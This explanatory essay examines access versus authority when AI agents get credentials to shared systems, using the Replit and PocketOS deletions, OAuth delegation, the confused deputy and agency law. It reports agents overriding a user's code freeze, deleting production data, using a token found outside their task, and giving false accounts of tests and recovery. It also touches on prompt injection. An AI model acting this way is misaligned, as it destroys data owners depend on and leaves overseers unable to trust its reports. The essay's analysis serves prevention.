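# Access and authority when people give AI agents power over shared systems

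## What access and authority mean, and what happened in the Replit case

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other software, often without a person watching each step. An agent tidying a mailing list might open the spreadsheet, look up missing addresses, delete the duplicates and send a test message. To do this, it needs access to the spreadsheet and the mail account. The person who assigned the task usually provides this by letting the agent do whatever their own account can do. Besides the person's own files, that account often covers shared systems such as an employer's customer database, a team's shared drive, or the code of a project with dozens of contributors.

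Software controls access by checking a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof that it should carry out a request. For a database, this is often a connection string, a line of text that contains the database's address, an account name and a password. The database will generally treat a person, a script and an agent the same way if they present the same string. Replit, which hosts software projects and supplies a coding agent to work on them, tells its customers not to paste the password from that string into a chat, a support ticket or a screenshot.

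The harm an agent can do with a credential depends largely on which system the credential opens. A production system is the live one that customers or colleagues depend on. Developers normally keep a separate copy for testing, where a mistaken deletion does little harm.

When someone gives an agent access to a shared system, i.e. one on which more than one person or body depends, there are usually several parties to consider:

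- the user, who sets the agent to work and gives it access;
- the owner, i.e. the person or body entitled to decide who may use the system and for what, such as an employer or the governing group of a volunteer project;
- affected parties, whose data or work is on the system but who are neither user nor owner, for example the customers whose addresses are in a database.

On a private project the user and the owner are often the same person.

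### Access and authority

Access is what a system technically lets an account or program do. Authority is the right to do something, and it comes from whoever is entitled to give it.

A choir member has a key to the parish hall so that she can open it for rehearsals on Thursday evenings. The same key opens the parish office, where the accounts and parishioners' addresses are kept. She has access to both at any time, but her authority extends only to using the hall on Thursday evenings. Someone can also have authority without access. The chair of the parish council is allowed into the office, but he can't get in if he has left his key at home.

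Now suppose she hires a cleaner who works alone at night, and lends him the key. The key opens the door for him just as it does for her, but whether she was entitled to lend it depends on what the parish council told her when it gave her the key, or what it would tell her if she asked. In this example, she is the user, the cleaner is the agent, the council is the owner, and the parishioners are affected parties.

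Computer systems keep a fairly exact record of access because they have to check it at every request. They record much less about authority, which may come from a contract, a policy, a conversation or custom. As a result, people can easily mistake a permissions page for a record of both.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he tried out Replit's agent by "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and leaving the code to the AI. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he wanted "a commercial grade app" and began posting about the trial on X on 13 July, its fourth day. Fast Company, quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, describes the project as a front end for a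 database of business contacts. Lemkin built the app entirely on Replit and used the database there.

Well before the deletion, Lemkin was having problems with the agent. By the eighth day he had learned to work around "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He also declared what Fortune (2025) describes as a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to production systems. In practice the freeze consisted of written instructions. According to a message from the agent quoted by Hackaday (2025), a project file named replit.md said there were to be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and required the agent to show every proposed change before making it. SaaStr's own account reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

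On 18 July, the ninth day, Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the production database. According to *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025), he noticed something was wrong when a batch process failed and he pressed the agent for the reason. Until then, the agent had been reporting that its tests passed. It had run a database push, a command that changes a database's structure to match the definition in the project's code, and the push deleted the records.

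Tom's Hardware makes clear that the usual figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, come from the agent's own message to Lemkin. The agent had been an unreliable source all week. SaaStr later published the same two numbers. It had the restored data by then and could have counted the records, but it may have copied the numbers from the message.

The practical damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. The data were real but the app was a demo, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which puts Lemkin's loss at around 100 hours of work. The whole trial lasted about that long, so the figure is probably an upper limit. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, quotes Lemkin as saying that if it had happened two to four weeks later, with the app in commercial use, "it might have been much worse."

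The agent then gave Lemkin false information about recovery. Replit had a rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, but the agent said that rollback did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. Hackaday incorrectly reported at the time that there was no rollback and that everything was lost.

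It is less certain why the agent gave this answer. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack is less sympathetic to Lemkin, noting that Replit's public quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes, so a reader of the guide could have caught the error. Lemkin largely accepted this, telling Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's statement and found out it was wrong.

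### What Replit changed

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." Athrappully reports that Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit does not seem to have published the postmortem, so the public record consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, Masad's replies and what SaaStr wrote later.

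At the time of the incident, a single database was used for preview, testing and production, according to heise online. SaaStr admits that its team had never imagined such an arrangement. Replit's most important change, which began over the following weekend, was to give each app separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that, under the new design, an app starts with a clean production database and its developer has to move changes across by hand.

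Other changes addressed the remaining complaints. Replit (2025) announced in its 1 August changelog that the agent could now consult the company's documentation and that a new database pane made it easier to tell development from production. Masad also promised a planning and chat-only mode, in which users could discuss a project with the agent without risking the code. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it amounted to an enforceable freeze. Lemkin, who had said he would never trust Replit again, was back to using it by 22 July.

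The separation has since become stricter. Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps, it can still view live data through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, still reach production when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

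A user who approves changes carelessly can still lose data. If a table has been renamed and the user does not confirm the renaming when publishing, the table's contents are lost. The protection applies to the database that Replit manages, but a project may also hold a credential for an outside database that the user added. A rollback now does not change databases unless the user asks to include the development database, and Replit's guide to rollbacks treats restoring the production database as a separate procedure.

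### Why "I panicked" is not evidence

Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's own explanation. Lemkin asked whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze", and the agent confirmed this, listed the damage and described "a catastrophic failure on my part". When he probed further, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking". At his request, it scored the disaster 95 out of 100. It had already written him an apology letter on the eighth day, before the deletion, which Lemkin found full of half-truths.

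These messages are generated text. A language model asked about its earlier conduct produces a likely continuation of the conversation, and when the person asking is angry and already presumes the model is at fault, a likely continuation is an admission of fault. Natalie Bidnick Andreas, of the University of Texas at Austin, makes a similar point in *Would AI Lie to You?* in Communications of the ACM, writing that what feels like deception is often a model producing whatever sounds appropriate to the prompt. The same caution applies to apparent candour. An agent that erased the production database of the software company PocketOS in 2026 also produced what lifeof_jer called a confession in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

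*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives two reasons to doubt such explanations. It argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any access to information about that process, and that sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the person asking, can produce a coherent but misleading rationale. Both points fit Lemkin's conversation closely.

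Experimental evidence also comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested how six leading models judged the age of a text's author, then disclosed the right answer and asked each model to explain its reasoning. The models attributed their errors to the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. However, self-criticism was not a sign of better judgment, since the model that named its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

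Such explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had other models predict how a given model would behave, both with and without seeing its explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were badly misleading, though. In one case, a model gave a reason for its choice in a traffic dilemma, then acted against that reason when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Explanations can therefore help on average to predict what a model will do, but they are far from enough to establish why one agent ran one command on 18 July.

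A query log would show whether the database had returned empty results just before the push, as the agent reported, but no log would show whether the agent had panicked. SaaStr and Fortune both repeat the two claims, and neither gives a source for them other than the agent's own messages.

### Why the freeze did not hold

The loop in which a coding agent works can explain why the freeze failed, without a theory of the agent's state of mind. The model receives the user's messages, the standing instructions and the output of earlier commands as text, and produces the next command. The platform runs that command with the project's credentials and returns the result to the model as more text.

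The agent received Lemkin's freeze as text, which presumably made a destructive command less likely but could not rule one out. The freeze removed no access, so the agent's database connection could still delete data, and the database had no way to check replit.md. SaaStr reached much the same conclusion, writing that enforcing a true code freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". If the databases had already been separate, the same push would have damaged test data.

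The case is therefore good evidence about instructions as a safeguard, but much weaker evidence about authority, because Lemkin's authority was hardly in dispute. He had built the app, the database belonged to his project, and he was running the trial for his own company. As both user and owner, he had the access and the authority to let an agent work on those records. The executives listed in the database were affected parties, but no employer, client or colleague had reserved the decision to let the agent work on it.

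### Three gaps between access and authority

In public discussion, people tend to group together cases in which an agent does something it should not have done. These cases involve at least three different gaps, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The agent may do what its user forbade, as happened in the Replit case. The user was entitled to grant the access and then tried to restrict its use by instruction. In the parish hall example, the cleaner goes into the office after the choir member has told him to keep out. The dependable remedy is to take away the access, which in the cleaner's case means giving him a key that opens only the hall.

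A user's access may be wider than their authority. For example, if an employee at SaaStr, rather than Lemkin, had connected the agent to the contacts database with a login issued for answering members' queries, and asked it to merge duplicate records, the database would have accepted every command because the login covered them all. But the employee would have had no right to order the merge, and perhaps no right to delegate it, even if the agent did it accurately and touched nothing else. A more obedient agent would not help, because this one would have done exactly what it was told. The stakes are higher at large companies. Fortune (2026) observes that a single bad deployment at a company like Amazon can affect millions, and an outage there involving the coding agent Kiro raised the question of how wide an engineer's permissions should be.

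The agent may also pick up access that nobody meant to give it. For example, it may find a password left in a project file, or a connection that a colleague set up for another purpose and then forgot. In the hall, the cleaner finds the key to the safe in a kitchen drawer. Neither the choir member nor the council decided that the cleaner should have the safe key, so asking whether she exceeded her authority by lending the hall key misses part of what went wrong. This also applies to the Replit case to a small extent, because SaaStr did not know that its preview and its live app shared one database.

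For shared systems, the main question is whether the user's authority covers all of the user's access. This question arises before the agent does anything, and it remains even if the agent works perfectly. The other two gaps often accompany a gap between authority and access. A user who hands over more access than they were entitled to give will often try to compensate with an instruction ("only read the sales folder"), which has the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze. A user who does not own the system is also less likely to know what other passwords and connections an agent could find in it.

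## Finding out what the agent will be able to reach

A grant is the act of giving an agent access to a system. To judge whether a user was entitled to make a grant, people need to know what it includes. Users tend to describe it by the task ("fix the dates on the order page") or by the folder where they started the agent. The agent may be able to reach much more, depending on how it gets its access and which other credentials it can find from there.

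### How an agent comes by its access

Many coding agents run on the user's computer, under the user's account. The operating system lets such an agent read any file the user can read and run any command the user can run, including tools that are already logged in as the user. In September 2026 Railway, which hosts applications and databases, added a command that connects an agent to Railway's services through the user's existing command-line login (*Changelog #0306*, 2026). Reusing a login is convenient, but it gives the user less occasion to think about what access the agent should have.

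Agents that operate a web browser can work similarly. If the user is logged in to a site, the site will accept the agent's clicks as the user's. South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that these agents bypass the controls that services place on their programming interfaces, and that their actions are nearly impossible to tell from the user's.

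A user can also approve access on a consent screen, and the service then issues a token for the agent. The token's scope lists the operations and resources it covers, and the token usually expires. Most services use a standard called OAuth for this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how this works at Railway, his employer. The user logs in through the browser and picks the projects the agent may manage, and Railway issues short-lived tokens that are not stored on the user's disk.

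Pasting a key is quicker. The user copies a long-lived key from a service's settings page into a configuration file or the chat, and the agent uses it as anyone else would. The key gives the agent whatever access it was created with, which may have been set years earlier for a different job.

Organisations that run one agent for many employees often give it a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. An administrator decides what the account can open. South thinks companies will most likely use a version of this in the near term, with details of the agent's model and provider added to its identity.

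### Impersonation and recorded delegation

These arrangements also differ in what the owner can find out later. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, gives the example of a nightclub where each member has a secret code to get in. If a member tells a friend her code so the friend can go without her, the club can't tell which of them came in, and the member can't shut her friend out without changing her own code. The draft calls this impersonation. It reserves "delegation" for access that the giver can revoke separately and that the owner can trace to the person who received it.

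Jones, Nadalin and colleagues make a similar distinction between impersonation and delegation for tokens in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. When an agent impersonates a user, the service that receives the token cannot tell the two apart within the rights the token covers. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names the user in its "sub" (subject) field and the agent in its "act" (actor) field. If the agent passes the work to a second program, a new token can name that program as the current actor and keep the agent's name inside the same field as a history. Under the standard, services may use this history only for information and must base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor.

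An agent impersonates the user when it runs under the user's account, works in the user's browser or presents a key the user pasted in. With a token from a consent screen, the agent may act as the user or under its own identity, depending on the service. A service account gives the agent its own name, but the log may then omit the name of the employee who gave the instruction.

In October 2025, South reported that services often logged an agent's request exactly as they logged the user's own, although the standard with the "act" field was already several years old. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal from April, explains part of the delay. The existing standards supply the field but no consistent way to use it across the different kinds of token.

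Recorded delegation makes it easier to trace an action and to withdraw the agent's access without locking out the user. It does not by itself reduce what the agent can open, because a token that names both the user and the agent can still cover the user's whole account.

### Calculating the reach

An agent may be able to reach more than the user directly gave it access to, because some permissions let it read further credentials. Developers commonly keep these in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, notes that such variables often hold database passwords, cloud credentials and keys for APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests to services). Bucci and colleagues add that most secrets cover more than one permission, so a secret shared for one purpose usually gives access to other things too.

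The full reach can be worked out in three steps:

1. List every permission that the agent receives directly.
2. Find every credential that those permissions make readable, and add the permissions that each credential carries.
3. Repeat the second step with the longer list until a round adds nothing.

Let R₀ be the permissions given to the agent, C(R) the credentials that someone with permissions R can read, and p(c) the permissions that credential c carries. Then Rₙ₊₁ is Rₙ plus p(c) for every c in C(Rₙ). The agent's reach is the first Rₙ that equals Rₙ₊₁. The procedure always ends because the number of credentials to find is finite.

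This example and its numbers are invented. Marta, a developer at an online furniture shop, asks a coding agent to correct the dates on the order page. She starts it in the project's folder on her laptop, where it runs under her account. The table shows how many more systems each credential lets the agent reach. A repository stores a project's code and its history.

| Round | Credential and where it is | What it opens | Marta's own | Shared |
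|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None; the agent runs under her account | Her laptop | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Code-hosting login in her home folder | 2 hobby repositories and 14 company repositories | 2 | 14 |
| 1 | Password in the project's settings file | A test database that four developers use | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Cloud key in her home folder | 1 private test area and 6 company storage areas | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | Token that a colleague left in a company repository | The newsletter service | 0 | 1 |
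| 2 | Connection string in a backup script in company storage | The production database | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Key in a table of the production database | The account with the payment provider | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | None | Nothing new | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | 24 |

Marta would probably say that she gave the agent one folder, but it can reach 28 systems, 24 of them shared. She uses the systems from the first round herself and could list most of them. The later additions depend on what her colleagues left accessible, and she may never have opened the backup script. She could always have got into the production database, so the agent has not gained any access that she lacked. But an agent that runs into a problem may search hundreds of files in a few minutes and try whatever it finds.

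The example also shows how read-only permissions can still lead to write access. Suppose Marta's cloud key lets her read the company's storage but not change it. She can still get the connection string from the script, and that string may well allow changes to the database. Datta writes that for Prisma Postgres, the database service he covers, anyone with the string can read and write the whole database. A customer can't restrict the string to certain tables or make it read-only.

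A hobby repository and the payment account each add one to the count, so the count is only useful as a first pass. For each of the 24 shared systems, Marta would still need to note who owns it and whether the agent could read, change or delete things there.

This estimate of the agent's reach can be too high because a credential is not always enough. For example, the production database may accept connections only from the office network, or the payment provider may also require a code from someone's phone. The estimate will be too low if the user overlooks a credential or is wrong about what one opens. Both mistakes seem to have happened at PocketOS.

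### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The company hosted its databases on Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), an agent in the code editor Cursor was working on a routine task involving the company's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

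Jer Crane, the founder, posted an account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent came across a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files at Railway. It needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses for the company's services. The agent used it to send one request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume holding the production data in nine seconds.

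The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume would delete them. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment system was still billing them.

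Crane had alerted Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The data came back about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports Cooper's statement that his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. That half hour evidently starts with their direct contact, so it does not measure how long the rental firms went without their records. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

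The recovery was possible because Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as a fire. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane therefore fairly described what he could see when he said that all the volume's backups were gone, but he was too pessimistic.

#### The scope of the token

Crane wrote that he did not know the token could delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He claimed that Railway did not limit its tokens at all. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that this token was for the whole account. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

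Abdelwahab describes those three kinds of token as differing in how much of the account they cover, and he mentions no way to restrict one to certain operations. A token for the production project alone would have let Crane manage the project's domains, but presumably it could also have deleted the project's database. Crane's complaint that a token for domains should not be able to delete data therefore still seems justified.

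Railway also treated the same action differently depending on where the request came from. A customer who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a deletion through the API took effect at once. Before the PocketOS incident, another customer had asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) after losing a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions as well.

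In the PocketOS case, the agent started with the files on the machine, and the first round of the calculation added the token and, through it, the Railway account. Even if Crane had remembered the token, he would have got the wrong answer, because he thought it covered only domains. When users add a credential to the list, they need to check its scope with the service that issued it rather than infer the scope from their reason for creating it.

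#### Who blamed whom

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed to block destructive commands. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they were part of its design and affected every customer with production data on Railway. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had caused the deletion by calling an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

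Some readers accused Crane of blaming everyone except PocketOS. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), he replied that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer", but said he had paid for safeguards that were not there.

These accounts mostly fit together, since each describes a different condition the deletion needed. But Cooper's description of an AI that had been "granted" the token is misleading, because nobody at PocketOS seems to have granted it. Abdelwahab, writing for the same company as Cooper, says the agent found the token on the user's machine. The Replit deletion involved a database connection that the agent was meant to have, whereas at PocketOS the access came from a leftover key. A user who had listed only what they meant to hand over would have missed that key.

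### The confused deputy

Crane could have deleted the volume himself, so the agent had no more access than the person it was working for. A different problem arises when a program can do more than the person instructing it. The classic account, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file in which the compiler should write debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it the right to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging information. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did,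 so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the customer's rights and its own. The compiler had no way to specify which rights to use for a particular file. He considers several fixes and finds them inadequate. Blocking writes to the billing file would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have to update the list of protected files whenever a new one appeared. Blocking all writes to that directory would stop some people with a legitimate reason to send output there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two sets of rights, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

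Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the file instead of the file's name, and he can't pass on a capability he doesn't have. The compiler then writes to the billing file only if the customer could already have done so.

An agent with a service account is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose a company's assistant can read every department's folders, and a trainee asks it to summarise this year's pay reviews. The file server checks that the assistant's account may read the folder, then sends the file. The trainee gets a summary of documents that the server would have refused to show her. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) attribute the return of Hardy's problem to the fact that the person who asks,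 the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate.

An agent that reads a mailbox may also follow instructions that someone outside the company has hidden in an email, which is known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a form of the confused deputy, because the agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's access. An assessment of a shared agent should therefore cover who can put text in front of it as well as what it can reach, since any of those people may be able to use some of that reach.

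### Another meaning of "authority"

Hardy uses "the compiler's authority" to mean what the compiler was able to do. Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro, computer scientists who further developed the theory of capabilities, use the word similarly but more precisely. They define a program's permissions as what it can do directly, and its authority as every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. A thief who knows the combination of a safe has authority over its contents in this sense, though not in the sense of a right the owner gave him.

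Miller and Shapiro's concept still helps in working out the agent's reach, because following credentials misses some of it. Many companies have a release program that takes new code from a repository and installs it on the live website, using its own passwords. If one of the 14 company repositories in Marta's example works like this, and her login allows changes to it, the agent could alter the live shop by saving a change to the code, without finding or reading another password. Marta's list should therefore also include any program that acts automatically on what the agent writes, and the systems that program can change.

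## Finding out who may hand the access on

A tenant has the right to live in a flat but usually needs the landlord's consent to sublet it. Computer scientists and lawyers have long distinguished the right to use something from the right to pass it on. Someone who has listed the shared systems an agent could reach therefore has to check whether they may use each one themselves and whether they may let the agent use it in their place.

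### The access matrix

The usual model of access in a computer system comes from Lampson's *Protection* (1971). It is a table with a row for each account or program and a column for each protected object, such as a file. Each cell lists what the account or program can do with the object, for example "read" or "write".

A cell may also contain "owner", and whoever has that entry can give any row any kind of access to the object. Anyone else can pass on access only if their own entry carries a mark called the copy flag. Someone whose "read" entry for a file carries the flag can let others read the file and decide whether they get the flag too. Lampson included the flag because there would otherwise be no way to stop "an undebugged subordinate domain from wantonly giving away access", i.e. to stop an unreliable program from sharing what its user had let it open.

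Suppose a colleague called Ivo manages the company's data at Marta's furniture shop, the invented example from earlier. Marta's agent has its own account, but the account can't open anything yet.

| | Customer table | Sales report | Marta's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | |
| Marta | read, write | read (with copy flag) | owner, read, write |
| Agent | | | |

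Marta owns her notes, so she can let the agent read or change them. She can also let it read the sales report, because her "read" permission has the flag. But she can't give it any access to the customer table, even if she works on that table every day. Only Ivo can do that, and he can let the agent read the table without letting it change anything.

Now suppose the agent impersonates Marta by using her login. It can immediately change the customer table and pass on access to the sales report and her notes. The missing copy flag on the customer table makes no difference, because nobody has added an entry to the matrix.

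Lampson's model assumes that the system attaches the sender's true identity to every request and that the sender can't alter it. A lent login breaks this assumption because the agent's requests carry the lender's identity, so the matrix can control an agent's access only if the agent has its own row. Cloud providers are starting to offer separate identities for agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, previewed them in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

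Lampson also noticed that his rules let people add access to a row without asking whoever is in charge of it. Ivo could give Marta's agent access to the customer table, and she might never find out. To prevent this, Lampson suggested also requiring a right over the row that receives the access.

### Discretionary and mandatory control

Most company databases use SQL, a language for storing and retrieving records, and SQL has its own version of the copy flag. If Ivo enters `GRANT SELECT ON customers TO marta`, Marta can read the customer table but can't let anyone else read it. If he adds `WITH GRANT OPTION`, she can also grant that access to others. The option is off by default. Ivo can later withdraw Marta's access with a command that also removes any access she passed on, because the database keeps track of who granted what to whom.

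This is discretionary access control, in which people who have the right to share something decide for themselves whether to share it. Its main weakness is that anyone who can read data can usually copy it. Marta could paste the customer table into her notes and then share the notes with the agent, since she owns them. The agent would then have the customers' addresses, even though Marta had followed every rule in the matrix.

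Mandatory access control is meant to prevent this. An administrator sets rules for the whole system, and users can't override them, even for files they created. In the classic military version, every file has a label such as "secret", and the system blocks copying secret material into a file with a lower label. If the customer table were labeled "secret", Marta's copy would need the same label, and an agent without clearance for it could not open her notes.

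Some systems can also apply mandatory rules to a particular program. SELinux, a security component of Linux, lets an administrator confine a program to certain files even when the user running it can open many more. This suits agents well because it doesn't rely on the user's restraint, but someone has to write the rule first.

Sharing settings are also evidence of what the owner wanted, but they are stronger evidence when they prevent sharing than when they allow it. If Ivo left out the grant option, Marta has good reason to think she may not share the table. If a setting lets her share something, that may only be because nobody changed the default. Many document services let anyone who can edit a file invite other people to it until the owner turns this off. To find out whether she is entitled to share, Marta has to look at what the owner told her, a problem lawyers have worked on for much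 longer than programmers have.

### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Agency law deals with people who act for others, such as employees who act for their employer. In legal terms, the person who acts is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. Where AI agents are also involved, "representative" is clearer than "agent" for the person who acts. The standard summary of the American rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). It is not a statute, but courts often follow it.

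Under section 2.01, a representative has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants her to take that action. A guess that nothing the principal said or did supports doesn't give her actual authority, even if it matches what the principal privately wants.

No employer spells out every step of a job, so actual authority includes implied authority. Under section 2319 of the California Civil Code, a representative may do whatever is necessary, or "proper and usual" in the ordinary course of business, to achieve the purpose they were appointed for. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give the example of an assistant whose boss tells him at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. He pays $150 for a courier, though others would have charged $100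 or $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had the authority, since the boss stressed the urgency and set no limit on the cost. The 2025 version of the paper cites a real case in which authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

Apparent authority, in section 2.03, protects outsiders. The principal may be bound by an act it never authorised if the outsider reasonably believed the representative had authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal did.

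DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a 2006 case in which a seller treated an email address, much like a credential, as proof of authority. Albert Arillotta shared an office with a company called Recovery Express, which had given him an email address at its domain. He used the address to arrange a purchase of old railcars from CSX Transportation, took the cars apart in CSX's yard and paid with a cheque for about $115,000, which bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, arguing that the address had made him appear to be buying for the company. The court disagreed, reasoning that if an address were enough, even the night watchman could commit a company to the same contracts as its president.

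Giving someone a job can imply more authority than giving them an address. DeMott contrasts the railcar case with one from 1917, in which Thomas Edison's company sent a man to hire singers for promotional recitals. The company had told him to make their pay depend on the takings, but he promised it unconditionally. The court let the singers rely on his promise because unconditional pay was normal in the trade and the company had given him the job of hiring them.

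Under Section 8.09, a representative owes the principal a duty to stay within her actual authority, even when she has apparent authority to do more. If Marta accepts a supplier's terms for an agent in the company's name, the supplier may be able to hold the company to them, but the company can still tell Marta that she had no right to accept them.

### When a representative may appoint someone else

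Section 3.15 of the Restatement covers the subagent, someone the representative appoints to do part of the work she agreed to do for the principal. She may appoint one only if she has authority to do so, and she is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. As with SQL, the right to do the work does not automatically include the right to pass it on.

Section 2349 of the California Civil Code sets out the exceptions more fully. Unless the principal has forbidden it, a representative can delegate in four cases:

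- the act is "purely mechanical";
- she can't do it herself and the subagent lawfully can;
- it is the custom of the place to delegate such powers;
- the principal has specially authorised it.

The Illinois case *Eldridge v. Holway* (1857) gives the reasons for the rule and its exceptions. A principal may be harmed if a stranger replaces the person they chose. But many jobs involve acts that anyone could do equally well, and requiring the representative to do all of them in person would be very inconvenient.

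If a representative appoints a subagent without authority to do so, the subagent becomes the representative's own agent. Under section 2350 of the California Civil Code, the original principal then "has no connection" with the subagent.

These rules are about people, but the exceptions help in thinking about AI agents too. Putting all the dates in a column into the same format is mechanical, while choosing which of two conflicting customer records to delete takes judgment about which one is right. Custom is harder to apply because it changes quickly and differs between systems. In a company where every developer uses a coding agent, a new developer can reasonably assume she may use one on the code, but she can't assume the same about the payroll.

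An agent may also pass work on to other agents. Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that even AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary agent, could create further agents to help with its task, and he asks when an AI agent should be allowed to do so. In Lampson's terms, Marta can give her agent access to the sales report without the copy flag, so that it can't grant that access to others. She can't set this limit if she gives the agent her password.

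### The objection that an agent is only a tool

People don't ask their employer for permission to do arithmetic in a spreadsheet, because using a tool isn't delegation. If an AI agent is a tool in the same way, Marta isn't delegating anything when she uses one, and the rules on subagents don't apply.

The law largely supports this view. DeMott explains that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense because it isn't a person with rights and duties. The program is an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The Restatement takes the same position. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an American appeals court held, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" a website.

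This view sensibly rules out "the agent did it" as an excuse for the user. An employer sometimes escapes liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own, but DeMott sees no such escape for someone whose program malfunctions, even in a way nobody could have foreseen.

However, even if Marta delegates nothing in the legal sense, the company may not have agreed to her using this tool on its customer table. Permission to work on something doesn't automatically extend to every way of doing the work. A decorator with permission to strip the paint from a door should still ask before using a blowtorch, even though it is only a tool.

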